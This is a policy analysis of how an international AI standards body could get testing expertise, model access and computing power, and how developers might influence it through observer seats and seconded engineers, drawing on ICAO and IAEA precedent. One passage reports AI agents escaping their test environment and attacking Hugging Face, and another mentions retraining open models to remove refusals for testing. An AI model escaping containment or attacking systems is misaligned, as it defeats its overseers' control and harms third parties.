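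Governments know more than the companies do about some questions. Judging whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon takes specialists in weapons as well as in AI, and much of what they know is secret. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for this with the US departments of energy and homeland security. A developer could report its model's answers, but it would often need government experts to judge how dangerous they were.

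Testing skill also exists outside governments and developers. METR, a Californian nonprofit, tests what AI systems can do without human help. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so universities can build on it. In February 2026, AISI announced that its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in total funding and was backing 60 research projects on making AI systems behave as intended. Komaitis argues that developers may lack local knowledge, since a researcher in Nairobi could notice problems with local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

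An international body could draw on these groups without employing them all. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that traditional standards organisations should handle well-established issues, while newer and more agile partners work out the technical detail at the frontier. Their case study was bias in language models, so the conclusion may not fully apply to dangerous capabilities. The choice of partners would also matter, because the newer groups they mention include both the government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, which developers founded.

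#### The cost of hiring testers

Pay is an obstacle to hiring experts into government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and warns that senior researchers would need more.

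But the total cost is small for a government. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost $35 million. It estimates that $84 million a year would let CAISI do everything the administration has asked of it. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, whose bill would put CAISI into law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, although the bill provides $20 million. The administration's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. Britain already spends roughly what IFP recommends for the United States.

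Even a well-funded testing team could be restricted by its own government. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the White House implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The tests continued internally. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's role. Senator Budd's office raised the halt in a letter to two White House officials later that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but in November ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent director. The United States therefore has testing expertise that an international body could not currently count on having access to.

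### Access to unreleased models and internal records

The word "monopoly" fits best here, because only the developer can decide who examines a model before release. Competition doesn't help. Google's engineers cannot read Anthropic's logs any more than a regulator can, so each developer would still have a monopoly over its own systems.

Developers keep many details of their models secret even after release. In 2025, they most often released notable models through an interface that lets outsiders send requests and see the answers, and they withheld the training code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large several of their biggest models are or how much training data they used. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan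 University's account of the Stanford report.

Outsiders can work some of this out. Epoch estimates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design. If it knows neither, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training computing power is public. These estimates are useful for deciding which models a standard should cover, but outsiders can't use them to learn how a model behaved during the developer's own tests.

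Records of that behaviour matter most after an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could examine the traces on its own servers, but OpenAI held the record of what the agents had been asked to do and how they got out of their test environment.

AISI is the main exception to this monopoly. It says it gets models before release and has privileged access to companies' development approaches. But it has no regulatory powers, so this access depends on the companies' cooperation. An international body that relied on similar agreements would need every developer to keep cooperating, even after an unwelcome finding.

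### What an outsider can learn from a model a few months old

Open-weight models let outsiders get around some of this secrecy. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, so anyone with the right hardware can run the model and examine how it works. In May 2026 Epoch put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, outsiders in May could work directly with models about as capable as the best closed models of January.

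Suppose again that a developer objects to a proposed test of hacking ability because it flags harmless models. An outside team could run the test hundreds of times on an open model, varying the wording to see whether the result holds. It could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would show what the model can do without its safeguards, and study the model's internal activity. The team could often tell whether the test was badly designed without seeing the developer's newest system.

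It could not tell whether that newest system had gained an ability that the open model lacks. It also could not check the developer's safeguards, since these often include filters that are separate from the model's weights. Two models with similar scores can also behave quite differently because their developers trained them differently, and published weights usually come without the training data that might explain the difference.

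The four-month lag also slightly understates outsiders' disadvantage. It compares released models, but developers can study their own systems for some time before release. It is an average across many abilities, so open models could be further behind in an important one, such as hacking. Companies produce most of the good open-weight models, so the supply depends on those companies continuing to publish them.

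How much the lag matters depends on the task. If a new AI standard took two years, as ICAO's usually do, open models would match today's best closed ones some 20 months before it took effect, leaving plenty of time to try out a test in public. But an open model that is four months behind is a poor substitute when deciding whether a company may release a model next week.

### The computing power to repeat a result

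Repeating a test takes far less computing power than repeating a training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. That fits on 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a well-equipped university could provide. Going by IFP's percentages, computing would take a little under $6 million of its proposed $84 million budget for CAISI. Evaluators of closed models normally use the developer's machines, so they need the developer's permission more than they need their own chips.

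Training a frontier model would be harder for AISI. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but one of the main machines in that programme, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has only 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.03% of the world total, which Stanford HAI put at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is already out of date, took 30.8 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would need nearly eight months to repeat that run if it did nothing else.

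This limit would matter to a standards body when a developer claimed that a safer training method would ruin a model's performance. Outsiders could try the method on a small model, but the result might not hold for a large one. Only the biggest developers and cloud companies could test the claim at full scale on their own. Several governments could pool their machines, but they seem unlikely to give up months of national computing time to check one claim.

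### How aviation and nuclear power compare

Few companies build large jets or nuclear reactors either. Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners, and only a handful of vendors can supply a big nuclear power plant. But many other organisations have enough expertise to challenge these companies.

The aviation authority of the country where an airliner is designed must certify the type before it enters service, and has its own engineers and test pilots. Airlines then fly the aircraft for decades, taking its engines apart for maintenance and collecting data from its flights. If one crashes, government investigators read the flight recorders and publish a report. NASA and Germany's DLR, both public research centres, study aerodynamics and materials and have their own wind tunnels.

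In nuclear power, governments had much of the expertise first. US government scientists in Idaho generated electricity from a reactor in 1951, before there was a commercial industry. The national laboratories still help the regulator. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops MELCOR, a program that simulates how a reactor core melts, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission can use it to check a vendor's calculations. Other countries have technical support organisations, such as GRS in Germany, that analyse safety for the regulator. The utilities that run the plants also know how pumps and pipes age, often better than the vendor does.

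Aviation and nuclear regulators still get much of their design data from manufacturers, so they are far from fully independent. But they have more people to question that data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone has well over 2,000 staff, while AISI has about a hundred technical specialists.

AI has no real equivalent of the airline or the utility. A bank that uses a closed model sees only its answers and cannot inspect the model as an airline inspects an engine. Aircraft also stay in service long enough for outsiders to get to know them, whereas developers replace their models within months. An engineer who has never worked for Boeing can calculate the load on a wing from the drawings, but nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will do from its design, so access to the system itself matters more than it does in aviation.

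That last difference also weakens the developers' position, because they can't calculate the answer either. They have to run tests like everyone else, and their main advantages are starting earlier and seeing more of the results.

### Which parts are close to a monopoly?

| Part of expertise | Close to a monopoly? | How a standards body could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | No, but few organisations have it | Hire former staff, consult rivals and academics |
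| Testing them | No, but testers are scarce | Pay for its own team and use national institutes |
| Unreleased models and internal records | Yes, for each developer's own models | Make access a legal condition of selling the model |
| Computing power | Only for repeating large training runs | Use public machines for tests and smaller experiments |

Governments could buy most of the testing skill they lack for about what Britain already spends, but they can get access to an unreleased model or a company's logs only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Without a right of access, even an international body with excellent staff would still have to ask developers what their newest systems do.

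## Would observer seats give developers influence?

An international AI standards body would have to ask developers what their newest systems do, so it would almost certainly invite them to its meetings. A seat without a vote would probably give them only modest influence. They would have much more if the seat also let their engineers join the working groups that draft the standards, as it does at ICAO and the IAEA.

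### What observers may do at ICAO and the IAEA

The best-documented case is ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), which drafts standards for aircraft noise and emissions. *Corporate Power and the Global Climate Regime* (Youriev 2020), a master's thesis that compares ICAO with the UN's shipping agency, describes a committee of 24 states and 15 observer organisations. Observers can speak and submit proposals at its full meetings, held every three years. Between those meetings, industry employees sit in the working groups that do the research behind new standards. ICAO has no code of conduct for lobbying and no rules on who may belong to a delegation. At the two meetings Youriev studied, the manufacturers' association ICCAIA supplied 23% of all delegates, more than any government.

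Observers can also submit papers to ICAO's Assembly, where the member states meet every three years to set the direction of its work.

The IAEA's written rules are stricter. Under its *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, governments nominate every committee member, and the agency decides case by case whether to invite an outside organisation to observe. The committees normally meet twice a year for up to a week, and observer organisations normally pay their own costs, which is easier for a trade association than for a small campaign group. The members vet each draft twice, so an observer who attends can object both times.

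Some industry observers are practically permanent. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) has had observer status for over 20 years and takes part in all the work of the transport safety committee and its expert groups, according to WNTI's *About the IAEA*. The World Nuclear Association (2026), a trade association, says it had three representatives at the committee's June meeting, including one from Orano, the French nuclear fuel company, and one from a logistics firm. They reported that national transport rules differ and that some carriers and ports refuse radioactive cargo, and they proposed a new project on the outlook for nuclear transport.

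Regulators need this kind of information, because a committee could write an excellent rule for packaging radioactive material without learning that shipping lines won't carry the package. But the association also proposed what the committee should work on next, which is a mild form of agenda-setting.

Companies have a larger role in the IAEA's Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which aims to make rules for small modular reactors more alike so that vendors can sell the reactors around the world. The initiative has separate tracks for regulators and industry. *IAEA NHSI Industry Track Topical Group 2*, a set of slides by IAEA official Fischer, lists four groups in the industry track. The group on engineering codes and standards includes 44 organisations from 18 countries, and the World Nuclear Association leads its work on standards for designing and building the reactors.

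The industry group sent a questionnaire to selected regulators in 2023. In 2024 it issued a working paper on how countries approve components that take a long time to make, such as pressure vessels. The two tracks now plan a joint document on the subject for early 2027. The regulators will probably start from the industry group's description of the problem, because it came first. However, the document will not be a safety standard, and manufacturers are well placed to point out where countries inspect the same vessel in different ways.

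### Fourteen industry delegates for every environmental one

InfluenceMap, a London think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, has twice counted CAEP's delegates. Its *Climate Negotiations at UN’s Aviation Agency at Risk of ‘Capture’ by Industry* (2022) found that companies and their associations supplied more than 30% of delegates at ICAO's climate meetings since the 2015 Paris Agreement. These delegates outnumbered environmental delegates by more than seven to one.

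InfluenceMap's update, *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025), puts industry's share at about 31% over four full CAEP meetings. At the latest, in February 2025, industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones 14 to 1. Its press release, *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), gives ratios of 7 to 1 for 2019 and 10 to 1 for 2022, and an industry share of 34% for 2025.

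ICAO's report on the 2025 meeting listed who attended but left out their companies. InfluenceMap searched LinkedIn for the registered delegates and also found many aviation and fossil fuel employees in the working groups. The method is reasonable, but some affiliations could be wrong or missing because LinkedIn profiles may be out of date and some people don't have one.

The ratio of industry to environmental delegates has doubled since 2019, mainly because so few environmental delegates attend. Youriev found only one environmental organisation among the observers, and the meetings he studied averaged 174 delegates. If the 2025 meeting was about that size, industry's 34% share would be 59 people, against four environmentalists. Two more environmentalists would have lowered the ratio to about 10 to 1. Industry's share of all delegates is a steadier measure, and it was already 33.6% across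 Youriev's two meetings, not counting any company employees on national delegations.

Neither measure shows who changed a standard. Youriev calls delegation size a good but imperfect proxy for influence, since a large delegation may do very little. In his comparison with shipping, industry made up 36% of delegates at ICAO and 38% at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), counting company employees on national delegations. These similar shares can't explain why the IMO had adopted a target of halving shipping's emissions by 2050 while ICAO relied on a scheme for offsetting aviation's.

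Youriev's explanation is that the aviation industry is more united, has closer ties to governments and works in greater secrecy. This is plausible, but he interviewed only three ICAO delegates, and environmental groups were over-represented among his interviewees. He later worked on InfluenceMap's 2022 report, so the thesis and the counts are not entirely independent. ICAO's members have since adopted a non-binding goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

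Attendance still matters somewhat. A large delegation can cover several working groups that meet at the same time, which four people can't. Youriev also cites a study by Tallberg and colleagues of 400 non-governmental organisations, including business associations, in five international bodies. It found that access to policymaking was the best predictor of high influence. This is good evidence for the value of having a seat, but it doesn't show that having fifty seats adds more influence.

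### What observers get for their trouble

Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks* quotes an ICAO spokesperson's response to the 2022 report. The spokesperson said that only countries make decisions, and that observers, who include environmental bodies as well as industry, provide technical expertise. CAEP's delegates have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which ICAO called "not unusual" in standard-setting because participants need to discuss privileged technical information freely.

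Observers can't vote, but they may still influence decisions because they help prepare the texts and evidence that countries vote on. The argument for confidentiality is stronger. An engine maker has good reason to withhold unpublished test results if its competitors could read them, and an AI developer would have the same reason to withhold details of an unreleased model's weaknesses. But a standards body can protect test results and still publish what each organisation asked for. InfluenceMap points out that delegates attend IMO and UN climate meetings without signing confidentiality agreements.

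The strongest evidence of observers' influence comes from CORSIA, an ICAO scheme that requires airlines to offset growth in their emissions above a baseline. The baseline was originally the average for 2019 and 2020. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, which would have made the average far lower than expected and forced airlines to buy more credits. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents about 350 airlines, led a campaign to use 2019 alone. ICAO agreed a few months later, in language that InfluenceMap thought reflected IATA's main positions.

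Similar wording is much better evidence of influence than a list of names, but governments were bailing out their airlines at the time and might have made the same change without being asked. IATA also seems to have failed when it tried to go further. In August 2022 it submitted a paper that appeared to urge the Assembly to keep the 2019 baseline until 2035, then apparently withdrew it halfway through the meeting. The Assembly instead set a stricter baseline of 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024.

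IATA was happier with the 2025 Assembly. In *A Reflection on the Outcomes of ICAO’s 42nd Assembly*, Reynaert (2025), who runs external affairs for IATA, reported "very strong alignment" between IATA's views and the results. Reynaert wrote that IATA had submitted 14 working papers and supplied expertise and data "that only operators of aircraft have". This is in some tension with ICAO's reply, because an observer that only answered technical questions would have no particular reason to celebrate the results.

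Decisions that align with IATA's positions don't prove that IATA influenced them, though, and a lobbyist has an obvious reason to tell members that the meeting went well. Many of the decisions Reynaert lists reaffirmed existing policies, such as the net-zero goal, the system for allocating airport slots and the principles for airport charges. IATA sought a real change in pilots' retirement age, raising it to 67, but got support only for continued data collection.

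Observers at ICAO therefore seem better at defending existing rules than at changing them. An AI standards body would start with almost no rules, so its first drafts would be especially important. Developers who helped write those drafts could later use their observer seats to defend the resulting rules.

### What AI companies have done so far

AI companies have already had several kinds of access to official standard-setting and diplomacy.

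| Process | Companies' part in it | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Joined plenaries, sent comments, attended separate workshops | Independent chairs |
| European AI standards, since 2021 | Supply many of the drafting committee's members | National standards bodies, by vote |
| UN Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Three company heads spoke | There was no text |
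| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed beside heads of government | The signatories |

The EU's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, joined the process when it opened in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Model developers also got their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected that this was privileged access. The AI Office defended the workshops by saying that developers were the ones who would have to follow the code, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

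That defence is fairly good. A chair who wants to know whether a reporting deadline is workable has to ask a company that would have to meet it, and the company has less control over how its answer is used when someone else writes the draft.

Industry has a stronger position in the European standards for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members of the drafting committee worked for companies or consultancies. The European standards organisations usually respond that members come through national standards bodies, which are supposed to balance interests at home, and that consumer groups and trade unions may also take part. Companies' share is well above their share at CAEP, but it has the same limitation as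 a measure of influence. The standards also deal mainly with uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the committee's membership is weak evidence of who would take part in writing rules for frontier models.

#### Briefing the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

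Few companies get access like this, but there is little evidence that it changed anything. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal had asked for testing, verification and incident reporting two days earlier, so Amodei can't take credit for those ideas when they appear in later documents. At the same meeting, the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, opposed a global regulatory body.

The companies also had to share speaking time. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told governments not to accept companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. An AI standards body could likewise let officials hear a company's claim and an expert's objection at the same meeting.

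#### Signing beside governments

More companies than governments signed the Paris Call when France launched it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

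Signatories have more power over a text than observers, who can object to a sentence but can't withhold a signature until it changes. Some of the wording here would suit a company that signs. The signatories jointly promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In their own part of the text, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives access to a few evaluators of its choice could argue that this is enough. The developers' promise to build ways of shutting down models, including during training and internal use, is much firmer.

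The final text doesn't show who asked for the qualifications. Governments that wanted more signatures might have offered them. Canada's version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée and Dutch versions add verification, so Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit notes that enforcement is also unclear. These are serious weaknesses, but companies might not have signed a stricter text. A standards body that treated them as observers would not need their signatures.

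#### A developer's own lessons from ICAO and the IAEA

In October 2023, Microsoft invited experts on the two agencies and several other international institutions to a workshop at its headquarters. It then published their chapters with its own conclusions as *Global Governance* (2024). The company suggests that AI safety institutes could work with experts from civil society, academia and industry to define safeguards for advanced models, following the example of ICAO's technical panels. Those panels are the part of ICAO where outsiders have the most say over a draft.

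The study also describes three layers of governance. Industry consensus standards come first, and domestic regulation and international agreements would both build on them. Microsoft puts these standards first because the private sector is pioneering the technology and has learned from operating it. This is true, but companies would then have shaped the standards before an international body first met.

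The study calls for more than light regulation. Microsoft also proposes that developers notify governments when they train highly capable models, and that governments license the companies that supply the computing power, of which Microsoft is one of the biggest. A licence might burden small competitors more, so the proposal is compatible with Microsoft's interests, though it does more than serve them.

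In one chapter, Julia Morse argues that norms are easier to shape early than to disrupt once established. She meant this as advice to governments, but companies could also follow it.

### Would developers contradict one another?

The first two of the four tests for a channel suggest that developers would have more influence in working groups than in plenary meetings. A standards body could keep them out of its plenary meetings and lose little, because it could collect their comments in writing. Excluding them from the working groups would be a greater loss, because somebody there has to say whether a proposed test can run on an unreleased model. Safety institutes, universities and nonprofit testers could answer many of the groups' other questions if they could afford to attend.

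The remaining tests are whether the observers' interests conflict and whether anyone could detect a slanted contribution. Aviation is a discouraging precedent for the first, because airlines, airports and manufacturers argue for the same thing even though their interests seem to differ. A strict emissions standard, for example, could force airlines to replace old aircraft, which would bring manufacturers new sales. One ICAO delegate told Youriev that airlines use contract clauses to bar manufacturers from campaigning for rules that would shorten an aircraft's working life. The same delegate said that British airports had once supported stronger climate policy, until airlines warned them that it would reduce demand. This is one person's account of contracts that outsiders can't read, but it would explain why the three groups agree.

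Shipping companies disagree more openly. Denmark, home of the container line Maersk, opposed limits on ships' speed that could have taken away its modern fleet's competitive advantage. Greece, whose shipowners run older vessels, supported the limits. Officials could hear both sides from ship operators.

AI developers currently look more like shipping companies. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Security Council the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. He also said that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model during the July attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports him saying that attacks may increasingly come from proprietary systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are proprietary, would have good reason to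 dispute that. The Paris Call looks like a compromise between the two camps, since developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but also endorse the benefits of open weights.

Developers have also disagreed about which agreements to sign. Google signed the EU code of practice but not the Paris Call. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

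This disagreement could fade, because AI companies also depend on one another. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A supplier might hesitate to attack a big customer's position in front of regulators, as an airport hesitates to attack an airline's. Rivalry would help even less where developers want the same things, such as cheap tests and limited disclosure. On those questions, the body would need to hear from someone who doesn't sell models.

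Others could detect a slant in an observer's claim mainly if the observer submitted evidence with it. If a developer says in a closed working group that a proposed safeguard would make a model useless, the claim is hard to check, especially if nobody records who made it. The body could require developers to put such claims and their evidence in writing before it changes a draft in response.

The allocation of seats would also affect how much disagreement officials heard. ICAO usually admits one association for each part of the aviation industry, and the associations settle their members' differences before the meeting. If the Frontier Model Forum had a single seat, officials would probably hear only the position that all its members could accept. They would learn more if a developer of closed models, a developer of open models and a large customer of both had separate seats, although industry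 would then make up a larger share of the delegates, which would look worse.

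## Would seconded experts carry developers' views into the body?

A seconded expert may help write a draft, while an observer has to persuade the people who write it. Even if they obeyed every rule on independence, engineers lent by frontier developers to an international AI standards body would probably bring some of their employers' views with them, but the body might still be worse off without these engineers.

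### Who pays them and who gives them orders

The IAEA asks member states for secondees, which it calls cost-free experts, when its own staff lack a skill or its regular budget can't cover one. Its leaflet for member states, *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), describes three types. A type A expert is in effect a staff member. The Director General appoints them, the staff rules apply, and the agency pays their salary with the donor state's money. A type B expert works under a special service agreement, the kind of contract the agency also gives consultants, and the donor state pays them directly. Type C, for experts from developing countries whose currencies are not convertible, is similar to type B, but the agency shares the cost.

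*Administrative Instructions on Secondment* (ICAO, 2014) describes two main arrangements for secondment to ICAO. Under a trust fund arrangement, the sponsor deposits money and ICAO employs the secondee. Under a gratis arrangement, the sponsor remains the employer and keeps paying the salary, while ICAO directs the work.

| Arrangement | Who pays the expert | Contract with the agency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
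| IAEA type A | The IAEA, with the donor's money | Staff appointment | Up to seven years |
| IAEA type B | The donor | Special service agreement | Up to three years |
| IAEA type C | The IAEA and the donor share the cost | Special service agreement | Up to three years |
| ICAO trust fund | ICAO, with the sponsor's money | Fixed-term staff appointment | Up to three years at first |
| ICAO gratis | The sponsor | Letter of assignment | Up to three years at first |

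Type A experts answer to the Director General and may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. The duties of type B and C experts are left to their contracts, according to the leaflet, and could be less strict. Only type A experts may see confidential safeguards information, so the type of arrangement evidently matters to the IAEA when the material is sensitive.

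ICAO bars all its secondees from taking outside instructions. Under its policy (ICAO, 2022), they are "not, in any sense, representatives" of their sponsor. They sign a conflict-of-interest declaration, must tell their supervisor immediately if a conflict arises, and should not make policy decisions. The IAEA bars type A experts from making policy or managing anyone.

The sponsor still has some hold over a secondee. It can end an ICAO secondment early, and both agencies need its agreement to extend one. ICAO makes most secondees wait six months before taking a paid job there, but it sets no waiting period before they return to the sponsor. That is normal for a civil servant on loan, but an engineer on loan from a company could go straight back to a business subject to the rules they had just helped write.

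### How much the agencies rely on borrowed people

At the end of 2024, ICAO had 83 secondees, 70 of them gratis, alongside 652 staff, according to figures it gave its Assembly (ICAO, 2025). That is nearly one secondee for every four staff in the professional and higher grades. Over two years, the number of gratis secondees had risen by about a third, while staff in established posts had fallen from 541 to 505. Money from outside the regular budget paid for another 147 posts, a fifth of the total. ICAO says that growing demands and tight budgets have made it rely more on outside money and secondees.

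The IAEA's public figures are less helpful. Its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 regular professional staff and 280 consultants in June 2025, but leaves out cost-free experts because it covers only people paid from the regular budget. Member states can look up general information about these experts on a separate portal. The agency has tightened its consultants' contracts to deal with conflicts of interest and commercial advantage, which suggests that member states had worried about both.

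Voluntary contributions made up about 36% of the IAEA's revenue in 2024 (*The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024*, 2025), which gives a rough idea of how much it depends on donors. Much of this money pays for technical aid to poorer countries, so the figure probably overstates donors' role in safety standards. But the agency's salary bill rose by €50.5 million that year, partly because it added posts funded outside the regular budget. In May 2026 the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, warned that relying too heavily on such funds could harm the agency's independence.

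A new AI body would probably face the same temptation sooner, because it would start with few staff and an uncertain budget. Developers would be the organisations best able to lend it experienced engineers for free.

### When a government lends a company's employee

Both agencies seem to have written their rules mainly for governments. The IAEA sends its requests to states, and for a type A post the state proposes at least three candidates. ICAO also accepts people from research bodies and "other institutions". Its examples of sponsors are a national civil service, an international organisation and a non-governmental organisation. None is a company, although a trade association might qualify as a sponsor.

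But a government can also second people who work for other organizations. From 2011 to 2013, China sent ICAO 21 people for a year or two each, and its aviation authority covered all the costs. They came from airlines, airports and air traffic control units as well as the authority itself, according to a paper China (2013) submitted to the ICAO Assembly.

Members of this group worked on amendments to Annex 14, which covers airports, and Annex 19, which covers safety management. They also worked on manuals, including the dangerous goods instructions that ICAO later used to ban lithium batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. They explained China's safety culture and the reasoning behind its regulations to ICAO staff and other countries, and China counted this among their achievements. Under ICAO's current policy, secondees are not supposed to promote their sponsors' policies, but explaining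 a policy is hard to distinguish from promoting it.

China's paper comes closest to showing that secondment changes standards, but it falls well short. A group that included company employees worked on the text, but nothing in the paper suggests that they changed any requirement. No published study appears to have traced a changed standard at either agency to a secondee. Secondees may have had little effect, but any effect would also be hard to trace because the agencies publish secondees' drafting under their own names.

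The United States could similarly nominate an OpenAI or Anthropic engineer to an AI standards body, and the engineer would formally be a government expert. The body would learn more by asking who normally employs a secondee than who sponsors them.

### Company employees on national delegations

A company employee can influence the body more directly if a government puts them on its delegation, because they then speak for a member state. In 2022, InfluenceMap identified over 20 people who represented states at ICAO while working for aviation or fossil fuel companies. An ICAO spokesperson told Eco-Business that nobody tells ICAO whether national representatives also work for companies.

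At the 2022 meeting of CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee, at least 16 of the 439 delegates were industry representatives on national delegations. They included people from Saudi Aramco, the Emirati oil company Adnoc and the airline Etihad, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*. InfluenceMap counted eight at the 2025 meeting. But that meeting had only about 230 delegates, judging by figures in the Irish Examiner's *Industry has executed a 'corporate capture' of UN aviation body*, so the share stayed at roughly 3.5%.

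These numbers are small beside the 72 delegates whom trade associations sent in 2025. The governments concerned also own all or most of Aramco, Adnoc and Etihad, so a civil servant might have argued much the same case. But these delegates matter because they can take part as members, while a trade association can only observe, and because other delegates may not know whom they work for.

ICAO's spokesperson also said it has a "robust" procedure for reporting and investigating doubts about its secretariat's neutrality. ICAO therefore applies its conflict rules to secondees, who can't take policy decisions, but doesn't know who employs some of the people representing the states that can take them. CAEP members proposed a group to discuss governance at the 2025 meeting, according to InfluenceMap. An AI body could deal with much of this problem by asking for each delegate's employer on the registration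 form and publishing the answers.

### Influence without instructions

Seconded experts can carry a developer's views into the body without being told to, and a ban on outside instructions would not prevent this. Suppose an engineer on loan from a developer helps the AI body write a standard for testing whether models can hack into computer systems. Nobody from the company contacts them. In their old job they always tested models shortly before release, so they draft a standard that requires a test at that point. It may not occur to them that a company could also test a model during training, before its own staff start using it. An engineer from a rival company with the same habits might not notice the omission either.

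A seconded engineer can also affect which problems the body tackles first. They might suggest starting with hacking, because decent tests already exist, and leaving the rules on companies' internal use of models until later. This advice is reasonable, but it also suits their employer.

A donor-funded expert can get close to decisions about an agency's priorities. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the US State Department planned to support a senior cost-free expert at the IAEA to help plan and prioritise its nuclear security work. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because the donor was a government that wanted clearer priorities and nuclear security is separate from the IAEA's safety standards. Still, someone who prepares a list of priorities has influence even if others approve it.

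Some of the jobs ICAO offers secondees also relate to contested rules. ICAO's *Secondment opportunities* lists posts on aviation fuels, drones, audits of states' safety oversight, and CORSIA, the offsetting scheme whose baseline the airlines campaigned to change. Many of the other posts are for translators, lawyers and project managers, who would have far less chance to affect a standard.

The first draft, which IAEA staff write with outside experts, probably matters most, because most comments on a draft concern what is already in it. If an engineer's draft requires a test every six months, delegates may argue for three months or twelve, but fewer will ask whether scheduled tests are the right method.

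The engineer also knows that they will return to the company in two years, when a manager there will decide their next project and pay. This can lead them to avoid writing a rule that their future colleagues would hate, even if the manager never threatens them.

### People who have moved between developers and institutes

Several well-known people have already moved between frontier developers and the AI safety institutes, in both directions, but they changed jobs and were not seconded.

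| Person | Before the institute | Role at the institute | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021, then a nonprofit he founded | Head of AI safety, US institute, from 2024 | |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK AISI | |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | Also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | The White House | First director, US institute, until 2025 | Anthropic |

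These cases show that people move between developers and the institutes, but not how often. They also give no sign that the institutes were lenient with any developer. AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 even though former OpenAI staff had helped to build the institute.

Christiano had also been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, until he stepped down to take the government job.

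US federal ethics law is stricter about future jobs than ICAO's secondment policy. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, it is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a company that has arranged to employ them later. The law also generally bars outside employers from topping up a federal salary, so a developer couldn't normally keep paying an engineer on loan to the US institute. At ICAO, the sponsor of a gratis secondee does keep paying them. British civil servants have to declare relevant interests, and some need permission to take a new job during the first two years, or less, after they leave.

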